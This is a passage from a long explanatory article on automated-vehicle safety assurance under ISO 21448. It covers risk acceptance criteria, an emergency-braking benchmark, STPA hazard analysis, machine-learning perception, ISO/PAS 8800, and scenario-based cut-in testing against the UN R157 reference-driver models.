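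**Positive risk balance (PRB)** requires automated vehicles to cause less harm than human drivers do. Germany's Ethics Commission on automated driving made this a condition for licensing in 2017, and the German car industry adopted it as its main guide. How much less is disputed. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, cite one report that favours deployment at a 10% improvement. They also cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which a car four to five times as safe as a human driver might be tolerable, but would have to be a hundred times as safe to be broadly accepted.

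### One vehicle, several verdicts

Suppose an automated shuttle causes one passenger death per 300 million passenger-kilometres. On the same streets, human-driven cars cause one per 120 million and buses one per 600 million. These numbers are invented, but their use would differ under each rationale.

The shuttle is two and a half times as safe as cars, so it has a positive risk balance against them. If it replaces a bus, it fails GAMAB because it is half as safe as the bus. If an inexpensive sensor would halve the risk, the shuttle also fails ALARP until the developer installs one. Under MEM, the answer depends on how far the passenger rides. Someone who rides 10,000 kilometres a year faces a yearly risk of death of 1 in 30,000, while someone who rides 1,000 kilometres faces 1 in 300,000. If the developer had set the limit at 1 in 100,000, the shuttle would be acceptable only for the second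 passenger.

Whether the risk counts as acceptable therefore depends as much on the comparison as on the vehicle. Under the EU rule, the manufacturer must justify its choice of comparable service. Where the data exist, it must also take account of accident statistics, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. ISO's list gives developers more freedom, so a developer could pick a rationale that its vehicle already satisfies.

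Even the single rationale of comparing an automated car with the average human driver can give different answers in different countries. Koopman and Widen put the death rate at about one per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. An automated car that caused one death per 100 million miles would be safer than the average American driver but more dangerous than the average British one. At an average speed of 30 mph, the EU's indicative limit is equivalent to one death per 300 million miles, about four times as strict as the US average.

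National averages also combine very different roads, drivers and cars. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest. The average includes drunk drivers and old cars with few safety features, while a new automated car may operate only in good weather. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) notes that the EU rule ties its criteria to the operational design domain. It also notes that UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, uses human driving as a baseline without mentioning the domain.

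The baseline also changes over time. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the US death rate rose 23% during the pandemic, from 1.11 to 1.37 per 100 million miles. A car 10% safer than the old average would have looked about 27% safer than the new average without any change to the car.

### The braking benchmark

ISO's annex works through an example for automatic emergency braking. The system is meant to prevent rear-end collisions, but if it brakes when nothing is there, the car behind may hit the braking car. The example therefore requires that unintended braking be no more likely than a rear-end collision caused by a human. ISO does not say which rationale this follows. Betschinske and colleagues interpret it as a positive risk balance, since the system should not cause more collisions than it could prevent.

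The benchmark is the average distance that people drive between rear-end collisions:

B = M / A

M is the distance that all vehicles travel in a year, and A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. In round numbers, US motorists drive 3.2 trillion miles a year and have 6 million crashes that the police record. Euro NCAP's *AEB C2C Test Protocol* (2022), which the European car-rating programme uses to test emergency braking, puts rear impacts at over a quarter of all crashes. Taking exactly a quarter gives A = 1.5 million, so:

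B = 3.2 trillion / 1.5 million ≈ 2.1 million miles

This estimate combines American totals with a European share, so only its order of magnitude is reliable. The limit is still demanding, since a car driven 12,000 miles a year could brake without cause only about once in 178 years.

ISO recommends using the highest plausible value for M and the lowest for A, which lengthens B and makes the limit stricter. Many minor collisions are never reported to the police, and these missing records have the same effect.

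The developer can then multiply the result by a safety margin greater than 1 and apply a factor less than 1 that discounts collisions caused by a human driver braking for a good reason. Suppose a fifth of the collisions were of this kind. Removing them would lower A to 1.2 million and raise B to about 2.7 million miles. With a safety margin of 2, the system could brake without cause at most once in 5.3 million miles. The developer later has to convert this limit into an amount of test driving.

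The comparison is too strict in one respect, because it treats every unnecessary braking as a collision. If only one in a hundred led to a crash, the system could brake unnecessarily once every 21,000 miles and still cause no more crashes than the unadjusted benchmark allows. ISO permits this adjustment, but Putze and colleagues point out that the probabilities used in it can depend on the system. For instance, a car that is routed along busy highways more often will more often have another vehicle close behind it.

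In another respect the comparison is too lenient. Emergency braking does not prevent every rear-end collision. Suppose it prevents 40 out of 100 but causes 100 new ones, as the benchmark would allow if every unnecessary braking ended in a crash. The total would rise to 160. For the balance to be positive, the system would have to cause fewer than 40 new collisions. Betschinske and colleagues suggest an additional factor to correct for this. The two errors have opposite effects, but a developer cannot assume that they cancel out.

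Several behaviours can also lead to the same harm. A car might brake for a shadow, or brake too hard for a real but distant obstacle. If the developer gives each behaviour the whole allowance, the car could cause twice the intended number of collisions. Putze and colleagues criticise ISO's example for not adding these risks together. Ciuffo and colleagues also want a combined risk for the whole vehicle, but warn that simply adding up the risks of rare cases can lead to wrong conclusions.

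The benchmark also does not account for severity. Euro NCAP describes typical rear impacts in cities as slow, with a high risk of whiplash but usually no worse injury. Unintended braking at 70 mph could be much more dangerous, but the benchmark counts it the same. Setting a separate upper limit on crashes for each class of severity, an example given in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, would address this.

### What an average criterion hides

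A developer can meet an average limit by making some people safer and others less safe, as in the earlier example of halving total deaths while doubling pedestrian deaths. Koopman and Widen quote a similar case from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which automation saves 1,000 car occupants and kills 100 more pedestrians. The net gain is 900 lives, but the pedestrians did not choose to ride in the car and get no protection from it. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that vulnerability, voluntariness and consent should all affect how much risk a road user has to bear. A 2020 European Commission ethics report is stricter: no category of road user should face more risk than before, even if the total falls.

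Risk can also shift between neighbourhoods. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that 11 of the 74 incidents of robotaxi interference reported by San Francisco's fire department took place around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The district is also one of the city's busiest for emergency services, so more incidents would be expected there even if robotaxis drove equally well everywhere. The count doesn't show whether that fully explains the concentration of incidents, which a city-wide average would have hidden.

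Better safety equipment can make a car safer than average even when its automated driver is worse than a human. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet that is 10% safer than average only because every car has automatic emergency braking, while the automated driver is worse than a person driving the same car. They cite an analysis by Goodall of one automation feature, whose early adopters had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off, after adjustment. The cars were still said to be much safer than the US fleet overall. The feature would therefore pass a comparison with the fleet but fail one with the same car under manual control.

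Some patterns of harm would be unacceptable almost regardless of the average risk. In another of Koopman and Widen's hypothetical cases, total deaths fall by half, but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. In a third, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but all the remaining ones are caused by cars rolling through stop signs. Real patterns are unlikely to be this clear-cut, but people would expect the manufacturer to fix an identifiable cause of death regardless of how many lives the vehicle saves elsewhere.

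ISO 21448 partly addresses this objection. Clause 7 requires that the acceptance criterion be met and also that no known scenario could pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. A developer who knew about the school bus problem therefore could not excuse it with a good average. This safeguard does not cover unknown scenarios.

The developer could set separate limits for pedestrians, cyclists and other groups. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) likewise distinguishes global criteria for the vehicle's operation as a whole from criteria for individual scenarios. Separate limits need more evidence, because each covers fewer events. If pedestrians account for a fifth of deaths, checking their limit from driving data alone takes about five times the distance needed to check the limit for all deaths.

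## Searching for triggering conditions and repairing the function

By the end of clause 6, the developer has a list of dangerous behaviours and a limit on the risk from each. Under clause 7, the developer looks for whatever could cause those behaviours, and under clause 8 changes the function wherever the risk is too high. Once the search has found a previously unknown unsafe scenario, the developer can make it safe by repairing the function.

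Clause 7 requires a systematic analysis of possible functional insufficiencies and their triggering conditions, but largely leaves the method to the developer. According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, the analysis can be qualitative or quantitative. It relies on expert knowledge, which the developer may support with inductive, deductive or exploratory methods. An inductive analysis works forward from a known cause to its effect on the vehicle, while a deductive one works back from the dangerous behaviour. The binding requirements appear only in short statements of objectives, which Putze and colleagues find sparse and abstract compared with aviation standards, so two teams could probably both comply after searching to very different depths.

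### Places to start looking

An engineer can start with the physics of the sensors. A camera needs light and contrast, so low sun, fog and a dirty lens are obvious candidates. Radar gets strong echoes from metal bridges and signs. If the software ignores stationary echoes so that the car does not brake for every bridge, it may also ignore a stopped car. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can pick up stray reflections from snow or spray. A team can do this analysis cheaply, before it has a prototype. But the analysis covers only the signal, not what the software does with it, and it will not reveal a gap in the specification, such as the one in Uber's system, which assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

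A guide-word analysis makes the team consider deviations it might otherwise overlook. The engineers combine an intended action, such as braking for a stopped vehicle, with a fixed list of guide words to get possible deviations: no braking, too little, too much, too early or too late. This works well for every action the team has listed, but it does not cover unlisted actions or identify what would cause a deviation.

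Expert lists of conditions do supply causes. ISO's annex, for example, suggests distinguishing rain, sleet, snowfall, accumulated snow, hail and fog, among others. But lists are weak at covering combinations. Forty conditions form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and few teams will examine them all. *DriveSOTIF* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a collision in China in which an electric bicycle unexpectedly crossed the road's median at night, while the road was wet and reflective and an oncoming car's headlights caused glare. A good list would probably contain each of these conditions, but perhaps not the combination.

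Field data contain combinations that nobody thought to list, but the public collections are small. Huang and colleagues mention one with 1,126 images of difficult traffic scenes and another with 1,500 scenes of unusual objects. A company's own fleet can record far more data, but mostly of common conditions. If a condition occurs once in 10 million kilometres on average, a fleet that drives 1 million kilometres has about a 10% chance of encountering it at least once. Even a recorded event can go unnoticed, because when a car fails to detect a pedestrian but happens to pass safely, its log may look like that of any other trip.

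### From a late brake command to a low sun

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a more elaborate deductive method, developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treats an accident as a control problem, in which a controller gives a wrong command or gives the right one at the wrong time. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, by Robert Graubohm and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig, examines how well the method finds triggering conditions for a Level 4 vehicle.

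The team chose one hazard, coming closer to a pedestrian than a reasonable minimum distance, and derived two hazardous behaviours from it. In the first, the car does not brake to a standstill for a pedestrian in its lane. In the second, it leaves its lane towards a nearby pedestrian. They then drew the control structure, a diagram of the sensors, controllers, actuators and surroundings, with arrows for commands and feedback. Using STPA's guide words, they considered how each command could be missing, wrong, too early, too late, too long or too short, and found 14 unsafe control actions. They set aside two that involved a remote human operator, because human error needs its own analysis.

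The table shows one chain through to its end. The last three rows are based on an example in the study. The control action comes from applying "too late" to the brake command.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | A person dies or is hurt |
| Hazard | The car comes too close to a pedestrian |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not brake to a standstill for a pedestrian in its lane |
| Unsafe control action | The motion controller gives the brake command too late |
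| Loss scenario | The perception system sends wrong information about the pedestrian, so the car reacts too late |
| Functional insufficiency | The sensors are not robust enough against glare |
| Triggering condition | The sun is low |

An engineer with a list of weather and light conditions could have written down "low sun" at once. The longer route is more useful for finding causes unrelated to seeing the pedestrian. In another of the team's scenarios, the controller gives no brake command because the car's estimate of its own motion is wrong. An engineer who only asks what could hide a person would miss this scenario, because the pedestrian may be in plain view. A wet road, which is on the team's list of triggering conditions, might cause the error if the car estimates its speed from its wheels and the wheels slip.

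The team derived 103 loss scenarios from the 12 remaining control actions. It dropped 48 of them, mainly faults in control units and communication networks, because they belong to functional safety. It linked the other 55 to 18 triggering conditions. Some conditions applied to more than 40 scenarios, and a single scenario could have as many as 14 possible conditions.

These figures come from a single hazard and a deliberately coarse list of conditions. Even so, checking all 18 conditions against all 55 scenarios means considering 990 pairs. A vehicle with 30 such hazards would have nearly 30,000. The team leaves open whether the method can scale and whether anyone could verify that an analysis had been thorough. The exercise took place on paper, so it cannot show whether the 18 conditions would cause problems on the road or how many others are missing.

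The analyst has to supply the hazards at the start of an STPA. The method does not find them, though several publications suggest that it does. Overlooking a hazardous behaviour is as serious as overlooking a hazard, because the analysis then also misses every scenario that would have followed from it. For instance, a car that pulls away from a standstill while someone is still crossing in front of it seems to fit neither of the team's two hazardous behaviours.

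The study cites an objection by Zhu and colleagues that STPA gives too little guidance on how to draw the control structure or derive scenarios, so the work turns into haphazard brainstorming. The Braunschweig team accepts that the guidance has gaps, but replies that the search for causes is systematic because it starts from specific commands. This is a good answer for the middle of the chain, but the last step, from "wrong information" to "low sun", still depends on what the engineers can think of.

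### Ice from a truck

In winter, sheets of ice can form on a truck's roof and slide off while the truck is moving. Putze and colleagues use this case to show how two insufficiencies can lead to the same harm.

The first is a performance insufficiency, because the sensors of the car behind can only partly observe the truck's load. The triggering condition is ice on the truck. The hazardous behaviour is the car's failure to adjust its distance, which does no harm until the ice falls.

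The second route is an insufficiency of specification, where the developer has specified an evasive manoeuvre that is inadequate when a load falls from a vehicle ahead. Here the falling ice is itself the triggering condition. The car may still hit the ice, as on the first route, but it may also collide with a vehicle in the next lane, roll over or swerve into oncoming traffic.

For each route, the developer can multiply the probability of the triggering condition (T) by the conditional probabilities of the hazardous behaviour (B), the hazardous event (E) and the harm (H). The sum over all routes gives an upper limit on the probability of the harm:

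P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(H|E,B,T)

It is an upper limit because one accident may follow both routes and be counted twice. With invented numbers per kilometre of winter driving:

| Factor | Route 1: distance | Route 2: manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Ice on the truck ahead: 1 in 10,000 | Ice falls ahead: 1 in 10 million |
| Hazardous behaviour | Gap stays too small: 1 in 2 | Inadequate manoeuvre: 1 in 5 |
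| Hazardous event | Ice falls: 1 in 1,000 | Car stays in the path of the ice: 1 in 2 |
| Harm | Ice injures someone: 1 in 50 | Ice injures someone: 1 in 10 |
| Product | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

Together, the two routes cause at most one injury per 500 million kilometres. A team that found only the first route would report half that rate. It might buy a sensor with a better view of truck roofs, which would not help with the second route. Keeping a larger gap behind every truck in winter would probably help with both.

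Putze and colleagues also differ from ISO's examples by treating the short distance or the swerve as the hazard, where ISO treats the collision itself as the hazard. This makes it easier to identify countermeasures, such as emergency braking, that can still work before the impact.

### Components without written rules

After the Tempe crash, investigators could identify the rule that made Uber's software discard an object's past positions. A neural network trained to recognise pedestrians contains no comparable rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of values that training has adjusted to fit example images.

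*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) described how poorly the standards of the time fitted machine learning components. It cited an earlier review that found about 40% of the software safety methods in ISO 26262 did not apply to machine learning. Engineers cannot trace a requirement to a line of code, practically test every possible image, or be sure that the network has learned what they intended.

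Guide words still work for the outputs of a learned component. An engineer can ask what happens if the network misses an object, detects one that isn't there or puts one in the wrong place. Tracing the error back to its cause is much harder, because the trigger may be a combination of background, texture and light that nobody has a name for. The training data also limit the network in undocumented ways, as in the earlier example of the construction worker in yellow.

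Mohseni and colleagues point out that neural networks are prone to the confident errors that ISO warns about, particularly when the input differs from the training data. Better estimates of uncertainty exist but take time to compute. One implementation for a car's steering network had to process each input 128 times. If each run took 10 milliseconds and the runs were sequential, this would take 1.28 seconds, during which a car moving at 30 metres per second would travel 38 metres.

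A developer who can't find the exact trigger can divide the operating conditions into classes, such as small vehicles at night in rain, and measure the error rate in each. This can support a claim about risk without explaining any individual error. The method fails if a class contains a rare subgroup, such as people in wheelchairs, that the network handles much worse than the rest.

### Errors that matter in sequence

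The error rate per image can also mislead, because a car takes many images of the same object. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) towards a stopped vehicle 100 metres away. Its camera takes 10 images per second, and the car can brake at 8 m/s². Ignoring delays, it needs

20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres

to stop. It can therefore travel 75 metres before it has to brake as hard as it can, and it covers 2 metres between images. If the camera system misses the vehicle in the first 37 images, the car can still stop in time. After 38 misses, it has 24 metres left and hits the vehicle at 4 metres per second (9 mph). After 45 misses, it has 10 metres left and the impact speed is about 35 mph.

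Two camera systems that each miss the vehicle in 10% of images can differ in safety. One misses it in every tenth image, so the car loses sight of it only briefly and can compensate by braking slightly harder. The other works perfectly in nine approaches out of ten, but misses the vehicle in every image of the tenth, and the car crashes. The second pattern is a realistic worry because consecutive images show the same object in nearly the same light, so misses tend to occur together. If misses were independent, the chance of 38 in a row would be 1 in 10³⁸.

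A safety requirement for the camera system should therefore limit long runs of misses as well as the average miss rate. The developer can start with a tolerable impact speed, calculate how much braking can be lost, and convert that into a number of missed images. This limit depends on the scenario, since a slower car or a more distant obstacle allows more misses.

The effect of a detection error also depends on other software. Many systems have a tracker, which keeps an object in memory for a few images after the camera loses it. If the tracker bridges gaps of up to five images, the first system's errors never affect braking. But the tracker would also prolong false detections, so a brief one that would otherwise be harmless could cause unnecessary braking.

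### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a separate specification for AI in road vehicles. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, written by engineers at Qualcomm, describes the specification as a complement to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 that applies when an AI component contributes to a safety risk.

The specification's largest addition concerns datasets, which it treats much like parts of the car, with requirements, a design, a safety analysis, verification and maintenance. Developers have to link each AI safety requirement to the corresponding data requirements so that each can be traced to the other. If the car has to recognise pedestrians at night, someone should be able to point to the night images that the requirement called for. Developers also have to monitor the AI system in operation and re-approve any modified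 version before release.

The Qualcomm engineers illustrate the process with a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. If a car is on an ordinary road beside the motorway, an error in its estimated position might cause it to offer the feature. Under ISO 26262, this hazard falls below the lowest integrity level, partly because the situation is rare. Screening under ISO 21448 does not consider rarity, so the hazard still requires further analysis.

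They derive nine requirements for the component that checks the car's location. It must combine satellite positioning, camera and radar, and its accuracy must fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is off by 5 metres. At least five times a second, it must compute a confidence score for whether the car is in a permitted area. If the score drops below 0.80, the system must alert the driver and slow the car in a controlled way.

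The engineers offer these figures only as a demonstration, and the numbers in one requirement can conflict. It sets a minimum of 99% correct classifications and a maximum of one false classification in ten hours. At five scores per second, ten hours produce 180,000 scores, and a 1% error rate would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong. If each score counts as a classification, the second limit is 1,800 times stricter and makes the first redundant. If an unbroken run of errors counts as one false classification, the two limits could be compatible, but a single false classification might then last for minutes, so the requirement also needs to limit how long an error can last.

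### When one network does the driving

The search methods above divide driving into sensing, planning and acting. An end-to-end driving model is a single network that turns sensor data directly into a path or into steering and speed commands, so it may not have these separate stages. Huang and colleagues describe such systems as the current trend.

The late brake command, the hazard and the low sun are still meaningful entries in the STPA table. The steps between the low sun and the late braking are harder to analyze, because a perception system no longer sends a list of pedestrians to a motion controller. An analyst who sees late braking can't easily tell whether the network failed to register the pedestrian, predicted that the pedestrian would stop, or registered everything but selected a bad action. Each of these failures would need a different repair.

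Researchers can try to reconstruct the missing steps. Mohseni and colleagues mention a visualisation technique that showed that a network trained to steer responded to lanes, road edges and parked vehicles. They caution that nobody has proven such explanations complete, and that designers mostly use them to improve networks rather than to support safety assessments. A developer can also train the network to output a list of detected objects alongside its driving commands. But the list is useful as evidence only if the commands depend on it, and the network may brake for reasons the list omits.

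Mohseni and colleagues suggest splitting learned components into smaller ones with smaller tasks. This would restore the points at which an analyst can look for errors, but it conflicts with end-to-end driving. A defender of end-to-end models could reply that written interfaces, such as Uber's rule for discarding past positions, also cause accidents, and that a network trained on whole situations might never have learned such a rule. A developer would need evidence from testing to claim this, since the network has no written rule to inspect.

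### Asking a multimodal model

Huang and colleagues tried to automate part of the search with multimodal models, language models that also process images. They started with 1,114 images of scenes difficult for perception systems, such as heavy rain, glare and unusual objects. Three commercial AI models generated captions and 5,570 questions with answers. Some questions were closed, such as how many vehicles are visible, and others called for an explanation of a risk or a recommended action. A fourth AI model checked the results. Human reviewers then examined 595 samples and found errors in 3% to 4%.

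The researchers trained eight small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 90% of the data and tested them on the rest. Every model became more accurate on the closed questions, with the range rising from 54–59% to 60–65%. The paper's headline improvement of 11.8% matches the relative gain of one model, which rose 6.8 percentage points, from 58.0% to 64.8%. If the test set had the same share of closed questions as the whole dataset, it had about 250, and that model's gain was about 17 more correct answers.

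An AI judge scored the answers to open questions from 1 to 5. After training, the average score rose for five models and fell for three. The smallest model improved from 3.84 to 4.30, while the two that had scored highest before training fell from 4.79 to 4.62 and from 4.76 to 4.61. The judge was the same AI model that had checked the dataset, and AI models had written the reference answers, so a high score partly reflects agreement among AI systems.

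The team also tried the trained models on real scenes from Canada and China. A model correctly described the risks around a snowplough and its crew. In another scene, a child was hidden in a flattened box on the road with only part of a foot visible. The human driver stopped in time. The model mentioned the boxes, a bicycle and the general clutter, but not the child. These models were small enough to run in a car, so this failure is weak evidence about what larger ones can do.

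Their speed also limits their use while driving. The fastest model took 0.59 seconds per image on a desktop graphics card and 2.16 seconds on a computer designed for vehicles and robots. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 8 metres in the first interval and 30 metres in the second.

Such models may be more useful for searching recorded drives, where a slow answer does little harm and an engineer can dismiss a false alarm. But the test images all came from a collection of difficult scenes, so the scores do not measure how many false alarms a model would raise on ordinary scenes.

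### Repairs and their side effects

Once a developer knows about an unsafe scenario, clause 8 describes several ways to deal with it. Each has drawbacks and changes the system the developer has just analysed.

An additional sensor is the most obvious repair. It costs money, needs calibration and computing power, and requires a rule for disagreements between sensors. Suppose each sensor misses 1 in 100 obstacles and reports a ghost in 1 in 1,000 situations where the road is clear, and suppose their errors are independent:

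| Rule for braking | Obstacles missed | Braking for a ghost |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1 million |
| Two sensors, either is enough | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 330,000 |

Requiring both sensors to agree, as Tesla's emergency braking did, nearly eliminates ghosts but doubles the number of missed obstacles. Three sensors produce fewer ghosts and miss fewer obstacles than one, as long as their errors are independent. If spray blinds all three for 1 in 1,000 obstacles, the car misses about 1 in 770 instead of 1 in 3,400. A new sensor can also interfere with an old one, as Uber's radars did with Volvo's.

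Developers usually repair a learned component by training it more on the cases it got wrong. This takes new data and can make the component worse at something else. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, for example, the larger models gained accuracy on closed questions but lost points on open ones. After retraining a network, developers have to test the old cases again to find out what changed, whereas in ordinary software an engineer can compare the old rule with the new one.

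A restriction makes the function less useful, and it works only if the car can detect when it applies. The Qualcomm engineers' hands-off feature was already restricted to motorways, and the danger arose when a car incorrectly located itself on one. Restrictions can also make a triggering condition more common. Putze and colleagues note that a system limited to traffic jams, or to following another vehicle, is more likely to have a truck in front of it. A developer who chose that restriction to keep speeds low would also have to reconsider the risk from the ice.

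Handing control to a human needs little hardware but takes time. A driver who needs five seconds to understand the situation travels 150 metres at 30 metres per second. The car in Tempe covered about 19 metres during the one-second braking delay in Uber's software.

The car's behaviour during the handover can be dangerous too. The Qualcomm engineers require the car to alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h or less if its estimated position drifts by more than 3 metres within 30 seconds, until it has recalibrated. This protects against hands-off driving in the wrong place, but it creates a hazard on a motorway where hands-off driving is appropriate, because another car travelling at 120 km/h would approach at more than 30 metres per second.

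Measures against misuse include warnings, driver monitoring and lockouts. At Delray Beach, the system was set to give its first warning too late to help. A warning after five seconds would have given the driver nearly five more seconds to react, though he might not have looked up. Warnings that early would also constantly interrupt attentive drivers, and some would look for ways to defeat them. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to fool than a sensor in the steering wheel, but sunglasses or low sun may be triggering conditions for the camera.

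To find such side effects, the team needs a record of how conditions, insufficiencies and scenarios are linked. ISO stresses this traceability, and the Braunschweig team built its own tables for it because neither of the two STPA software tools it examined could store the links properly. If a new camera changes how the car responds to a condition, every scenario linked to that condition has to be checked again. Some conditions in the Braunschweig study were linked to more than 40 scenarios.

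## Testing the scenarios that have been identified

After a repair, the developer has to check that the car now handles the scenario that prompted the change and still handles the others. Clause 9 of ISO 21448 covers how to plan these checks, and clause 10 covers how to test known scenarios.

According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the plan has to consider "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space", and developers have to justify the effort they put into each method. The 2019 edition of the ISO standard lists 14 ways to derive tests. One is to test boundary values, so a system allowed to drive at up to 45 mph needs tests at 44, 45 and 46 mph. Another is to group inputs that the system should treat alike and test a few from each group. Grouping is less reliable for a learned component, because two images that look the same to an engineer may produce different outputs.

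ISO also expects developers to test each release against every triggering condition that has led to potentially hazardous behaviour, unless they can justify a narrower scope. The list of tests therefore tends to grow throughout a project.

*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2020) explains why developers test scenarios instead of just driving long distances. It describes the distance-based approach as infeasible from Level 3 upwards, and scenario-based testing as a possible replacement, but only if the developer can defend the assumptions behind each step.

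### Sensing, planning and acting

Clause 10 divides the tests by what each part of the car does. The methods in the table come from the 2019 edition.

| Part | What the developer checks | Examples of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Whether the car registers what is around it | Measure range and resolution; test in cold, damp and poor light; age the sensor artificially |
| Planning | Whether the software acts when it should and otherwise holds back | Add noise to the inputs; feed in known triggering conditions |
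| Actuation | Whether the brakes and steering carry out commands | Measure precision and timing; vary temperature and load |
| Whole vehicle | Whether the parts work together, and whether people can control the result | Feed in flipped images or radar ghosts; test with drivers, including foreseeable misuse |

Developers can do much of the testing of sensing with recordings. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) points out that they can collect the data before the other components exist and reuse it when those components change. Tests on recordings are open-loop, meaning the car's output doesn't affect what happens next.

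Recordings are less useful for testing planning. If new software brakes a second earlier than the old software did, the recording still shows the view from a car that had not yet braked. A closed-loop test avoids this problem because the surroundings respond to the car. Testing each stage separately is also harder with an end-to-end network that has no distinct stages.

Passing each test separately is not enough. In Tempe, for example, the problem lay in the software between the radar and the brakes.

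### From a sentence to a test

"A slower car in the next lane moves in front of the automated car" is a functional scenario. Engineers can't test it yet because it leaves out the distances and speeds that determine whether the manoeuvre is dangerous. A logical scenario adds parameters with ranges, and a concrete scenario gives each parameter one value.

| Level | The cut-in |
|---|---|
| Functional | A slower car moves in front of the automated car |
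| Logical | Initial gap 5 to 50 m; relative speed 2 to 15 m/s; lateral speed 0.2 to 2 m/s |
| Concrete | Initial gap 15 m; relative speed 10 m/s; lateral speed 1 m/s |

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) requires concrete parameter values so that testers can repeat a scenario and run it with different test methods. If a scenario has three parameters, combining ten values of each gives 1,000 concrete tests, and combining a hundred values of each gives a million.

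The ranges can come from recorded traffic. Reichenbächer and colleagues divide recorded drives from production cars into actions such as "change lane" and "decelerate", then fit a curve to each action. In their example, the curve is a polynomial with six coefficients, which a simulator can use to replay the manoeuvre.

The parameters also probably depend on each other. If drivers who approach a lane change at very different speeds usually leave larger gaps, an evenly spaced grid will contain many cut-ins that hardly anyone makes. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) examined three types of scenario from UN Regulation 157 and found that the choice of parameters influences the results. How much it influences them depends on the scenario type, the driver model and the test criteria.

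### Which collisions a driver could avoid

Some cut-ins are so sudden that no driver could avoid a collision, so a crash in a test does not always count against the automated car. UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems to avoid causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An annex to the regulation provides two models of a "competent and careful" driver as guidance on what is preventable.

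In a cut-in, the first model works as follows:

1. The other car's centre moves more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane.
2. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. After another 0.75 seconds, the driver starts to brake if the cars are less than 2 seconds from colliding at their current speeds.
4. The braking increases over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 20 m/s and the other car at 10 m/s. Both are 2 m wide and start in the middle of lanes 3.5 m wide. The initial gap is the distance between them when the side of the other car reaches the lane line. By then, the other car has moved 0.75 m sideways, and it passed the 0.375 m threshold halfway. If it moves sideways at v m/s, braking therefore starts 1.15 − 0.375/v seconds after it reaches the line.

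Once braking starts, the gap shrinks by about another 9.5 m before the two speeds match. The smallest gap at which the model driver can avoid a collision is therefore

9.5 + 10 × (1.15 − 0.375/v) metres.

| Lateral speed | Braking starts after | Smallest avoidable gap | Result with a gap of 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 s | 13.5 m | No collision, 1.5 m to spare |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.78 s | 17.2 m | Collision at a relative speed of 5.8 m/s |
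| 1.5 m/s | 0.90 s | 18.5 m | Collision at a relative speed of 7.3 m/s |

With a gap of 15 m, an automated car that crashes in the first case has performed worse than the model driver, while crashes in the other two cases count as unpreventable. Relative speed matters even more. At a lateral speed of 1 m/s, halving the relative speed to 5 m/s reduces the smallest gap at which a collision is avoidable from 17.2 m to 6.9 m.

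An automated car may do better than the model. If it starts the same braking half a second after the other car crosses the 0.375 m threshold, it needs only 10.7 m in the second case. UNECE expects automated systems to prevent some collisions that a human could not.

The developer still has to consider how often the unavoidable cases occur. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that, under clause 10, the risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable if their probability meets the validation targets. In a hypothetical example, if a car meets a cut-in every 1,000 km and one in 100,000 cut-ins leads to a collision, there is one such collision every 100 million km. A developer who knows only that the car passed 990 of 1,000 tests cannot calculate this rate.

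### How good the reference drivers are

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman compared both UN models with real drivers in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (2024). They reconstructed 38 cut-in near-crashes from a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers, then replaced each driver's evasive braking with a model's response. With no response, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision.

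The first model braked in 34 events. In 27 of these it reacted later than the human had, and the median delay across all 34 was half a second. It crashed in three events that the human drivers had survived, and in all three the other car moved sideways relatively fast. This fits the calculation above, because the model's reaction time stays the same however sudden the cut-in is.

The second model predicts whether the cars' paths will cross and brakes in proportion to the threat. It had no crashes and reacted earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, with a median difference of 0.7 seconds across all events. In five events it braked more than two seconds earlier, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

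An automated car could therefore meet the first standard and still have collisions that ordinary drivers avoid. The second standard may be too strict, because a model that brakes at every small sideways movement can avoid collisions that a careful human could not.

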